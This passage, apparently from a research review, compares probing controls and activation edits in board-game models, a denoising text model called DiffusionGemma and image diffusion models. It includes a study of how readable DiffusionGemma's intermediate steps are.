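In the study, directions taken from linear probes moved the taxi in at most 59.0% of cases, while directions computed as differences between averages moved it in 93.0%, so the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. Chen and colleagues used probe gradients, so their results may understate how far depth edits can move a scene.

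### Which controls the image studies ran

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. In "the dog saw the cat", the real labels are article, noun, verb, article, noun, while the control might label "the" as "verb" both times and "dog" as "adjective". If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could do well on new sentences, so the test wouldn't separate probes that memorise easily from those that don't.

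Control scores depend on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activations reveal which word it is reading.

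*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

Two recent language-model studies used probing controls that don't depend on a vocabulary and so would transfer to images, including depth maps. One control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, to rule out the possibility that the probes detect only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanges whole sequences of labels between examples. In its bracket-matching task, probes trained on the exchanged labels scored about 0.24, the same as guessing from position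 alone, while probes trained on the real labels scored 1.000.

A control for depth would train a probe on pictures paired with other pictures' depth maps. Suppose the nearness values in three pictures are 8, 9 and 7 at the bottom of the frame and 1, 3 and 2 at the top. After the maps are shuffled, the values might be 9, 7 and 8 at the bottom and 3, 2 and 1 at the top. The bottom is still nearer in every picture, so the probe can learn the typical layout but nothing about a particular scene. The difference in accuracy between the real probe and this one would measure what the real probe recovers beyond layout. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues ran this control, although it needs no new pictures.

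| Control | Language-model example | Image or video example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues; Du and colleagues, for normals only |
| Most common answer at each position | Nanda and colleagues | None found for depth |
| Labels exchanged between examples | *Refit the Probe* | None found; Yamamoto and colleagues exchanged activations instead |
| Test outside the training range | Gurnee and Tegmark | Ding, for camera direction |
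| Comparison of linear and nonlinear probes | Gurnee and Tegmark | Hong and colleagues |
| Comparison edit with a different vector | Beckmann and colleagues | Kneifl and colleagues, for motion |

An untrained network can be an unreliable baseline. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes on an untrained network were 34% to 37% accurate, although always answering "empty" would be right about half the time. In Li and colleagues' study, linear probes on an untrained network were over 70% accurate. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe was poorly fitted. Nanda and colleagues also used a baseline that guesses the most common label for each square at each move, which was 61.8% accurate and is easier to interpret. The equivalent for images is the average depth map.

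Li and colleagues followed the advice in Belinkov's 2021 review of probing and supplemented their probes with interventions on the model's activations. Chen and colleagues did the same for images. Belinkov also points out that probing can test only for properties researchers have thought to label. For example, a study of the Othello model that used only linear probes for black and white would have missed the model's representation of the board.

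Even a well-controlled intervention can leave doubt about whether a model needs the information it targets. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction doesn't test this, because a new probe may still find the information elsewhere in the activations. The same objection applies to experiments that remove one depth direction from a vision network.

### A text model that works by denoising

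Google's DiffusionGemma falls between the two kinds of generator. It is an open model with 26 billion weights that produces whole blocks of text at once (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). It starts with a block of random tokens and revises them over at most 48 steps, usually 12 to 16. It can change any token at any step, and it produces longer answers one block after another.

Each position also passes a vector to the next step:

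s = Σ_w P(w) · e_w

P(w) is the probability that the model assigns to word w at that position, and e_w is the vector that represents it. The result is an average over possible words, much as a predicted clean image is an average over possible pictures. Researchers can list the candidate words and their probabilities, but they have no such list for the scenes blended in a blurred picture.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined how much of DiffusionGemma's computation people can follow. They measured its "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of computation between two states that a person can read. This depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the matching model that writes one token at a time, if the states between steps are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

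To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to the few most likely words. Keeping only words with a probability above 3% didn't reduce performance on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even at the first steps, over 85% of the retained words matched or resembled words at the same or nearby positions in the final text. A later analysis, *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning*, reports that the most likely word alone is enough for good performance, with rare exceptions. These results support the lower figure, though Engels and colleagues warn that their argument isn't conclusive.

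Several details resemble image sampling. When a user asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model predicted at the first step that the text would end by about position 55 to 60, and the final answer had 50 tokens. The model had settled the answer's approximate length before most of its words. Spatial frequencies can't explain this, because the noise consists of random words. But the request for two sentences largely determines the length, so this example differs from image sampling, where depth appears early although no caption specifies it.

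In another prompt, the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. At an early step it gave equal weight to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, which would put all the later words in different positions. This is like a picture with a faint bed on each side. The model then settled on 9, which would be right if 400 counted, and corrected this to 8 after filling in the reasoning. In other cases an early answer became fixed before the reasoning was complete, much as a picture's layout becomes hard to change.

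A third example points to a possible gap in the image studies. Engels and colleagues asked a model for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to compute later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The final text therefore omitted a digit that the calculation had used. Chen and colleagues and Hong and colleagues took their labels from finished images, so their probes couldn't detect a temporary geometric layout that the model later abandoned.

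The audit mostly examines what passes between steps and doesn't probe the layers for a world state. The closest equivalent for Stable Diffusion would be to study the predicted clean images. Running the depth test on those images would provide a fair baseline for the probes, but nobody has done this yet.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Othello and taxi models | DiffusionGemma | Image and video diffusion models |
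| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where researchers look | Layers, after each move | Predictions between steps | Layers, at each denoising step |
| Typical label | State of the board, or one location | Words of the final text | Depth or another property at every pixel |
| Source of the label | Exact computation | The final text itself | Another network's estimate, or measurements of real scenes |
| When the output becomes fixed | One move at a time | Gradually, within each block | Layout in the early steps, detail later |
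| What passes to the next step | All earlier moves and their activations | Tokens and averaged word vectors | The latent |

The last row shows a difference in how the models carry information forward. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model tracks its location by reading the encoded positions from several previous moves. An image model can carry a depth map forward only through the latent, so the map's persistence through sampling partly reflects what the latent preserves.

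Labels also affect how informative the scores are. Nanda and colleagues could train on up to 3.5 million games with exact labels, and a perfect probe would score 100%. Chen and colleagues had 246 training pictures, and nobody knows the lowest error that a perfect depth probe could reach against MiDaS's estimates. On the other hand, each position in an image layer has to encode only its own depth, while a single Othello activation has to encode all 64 squares.

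The edits in language models look much stronger. Li and colleagues' edits removed about 96% of the errors. For object masks, Chen and colleagues' edits closed about 43% of the gap between the original overlap and a perfect match. Their depth edits reduced the error by 38%, which is about 80% of the possible improvement if the probe's own error at step 5, 0.53, is a rough lower limit. In Kneifl and colleagues' video models, the ball reversed direction in 31% to 45% of clips.

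Part of this difference comes from the task. Othello researchers check the next move immediately after the edit, and only a few squares determine whether it is legal. An edit to an image has to persist through at least ten more denoising steps before another network measures the result. A fairer comparison would check the predicted clean image immediately after the edit. If the object had moved fully in that image but returned during later steps, the weak final result would be due more to the sampling process than to a weak link between the depth code and the picture.
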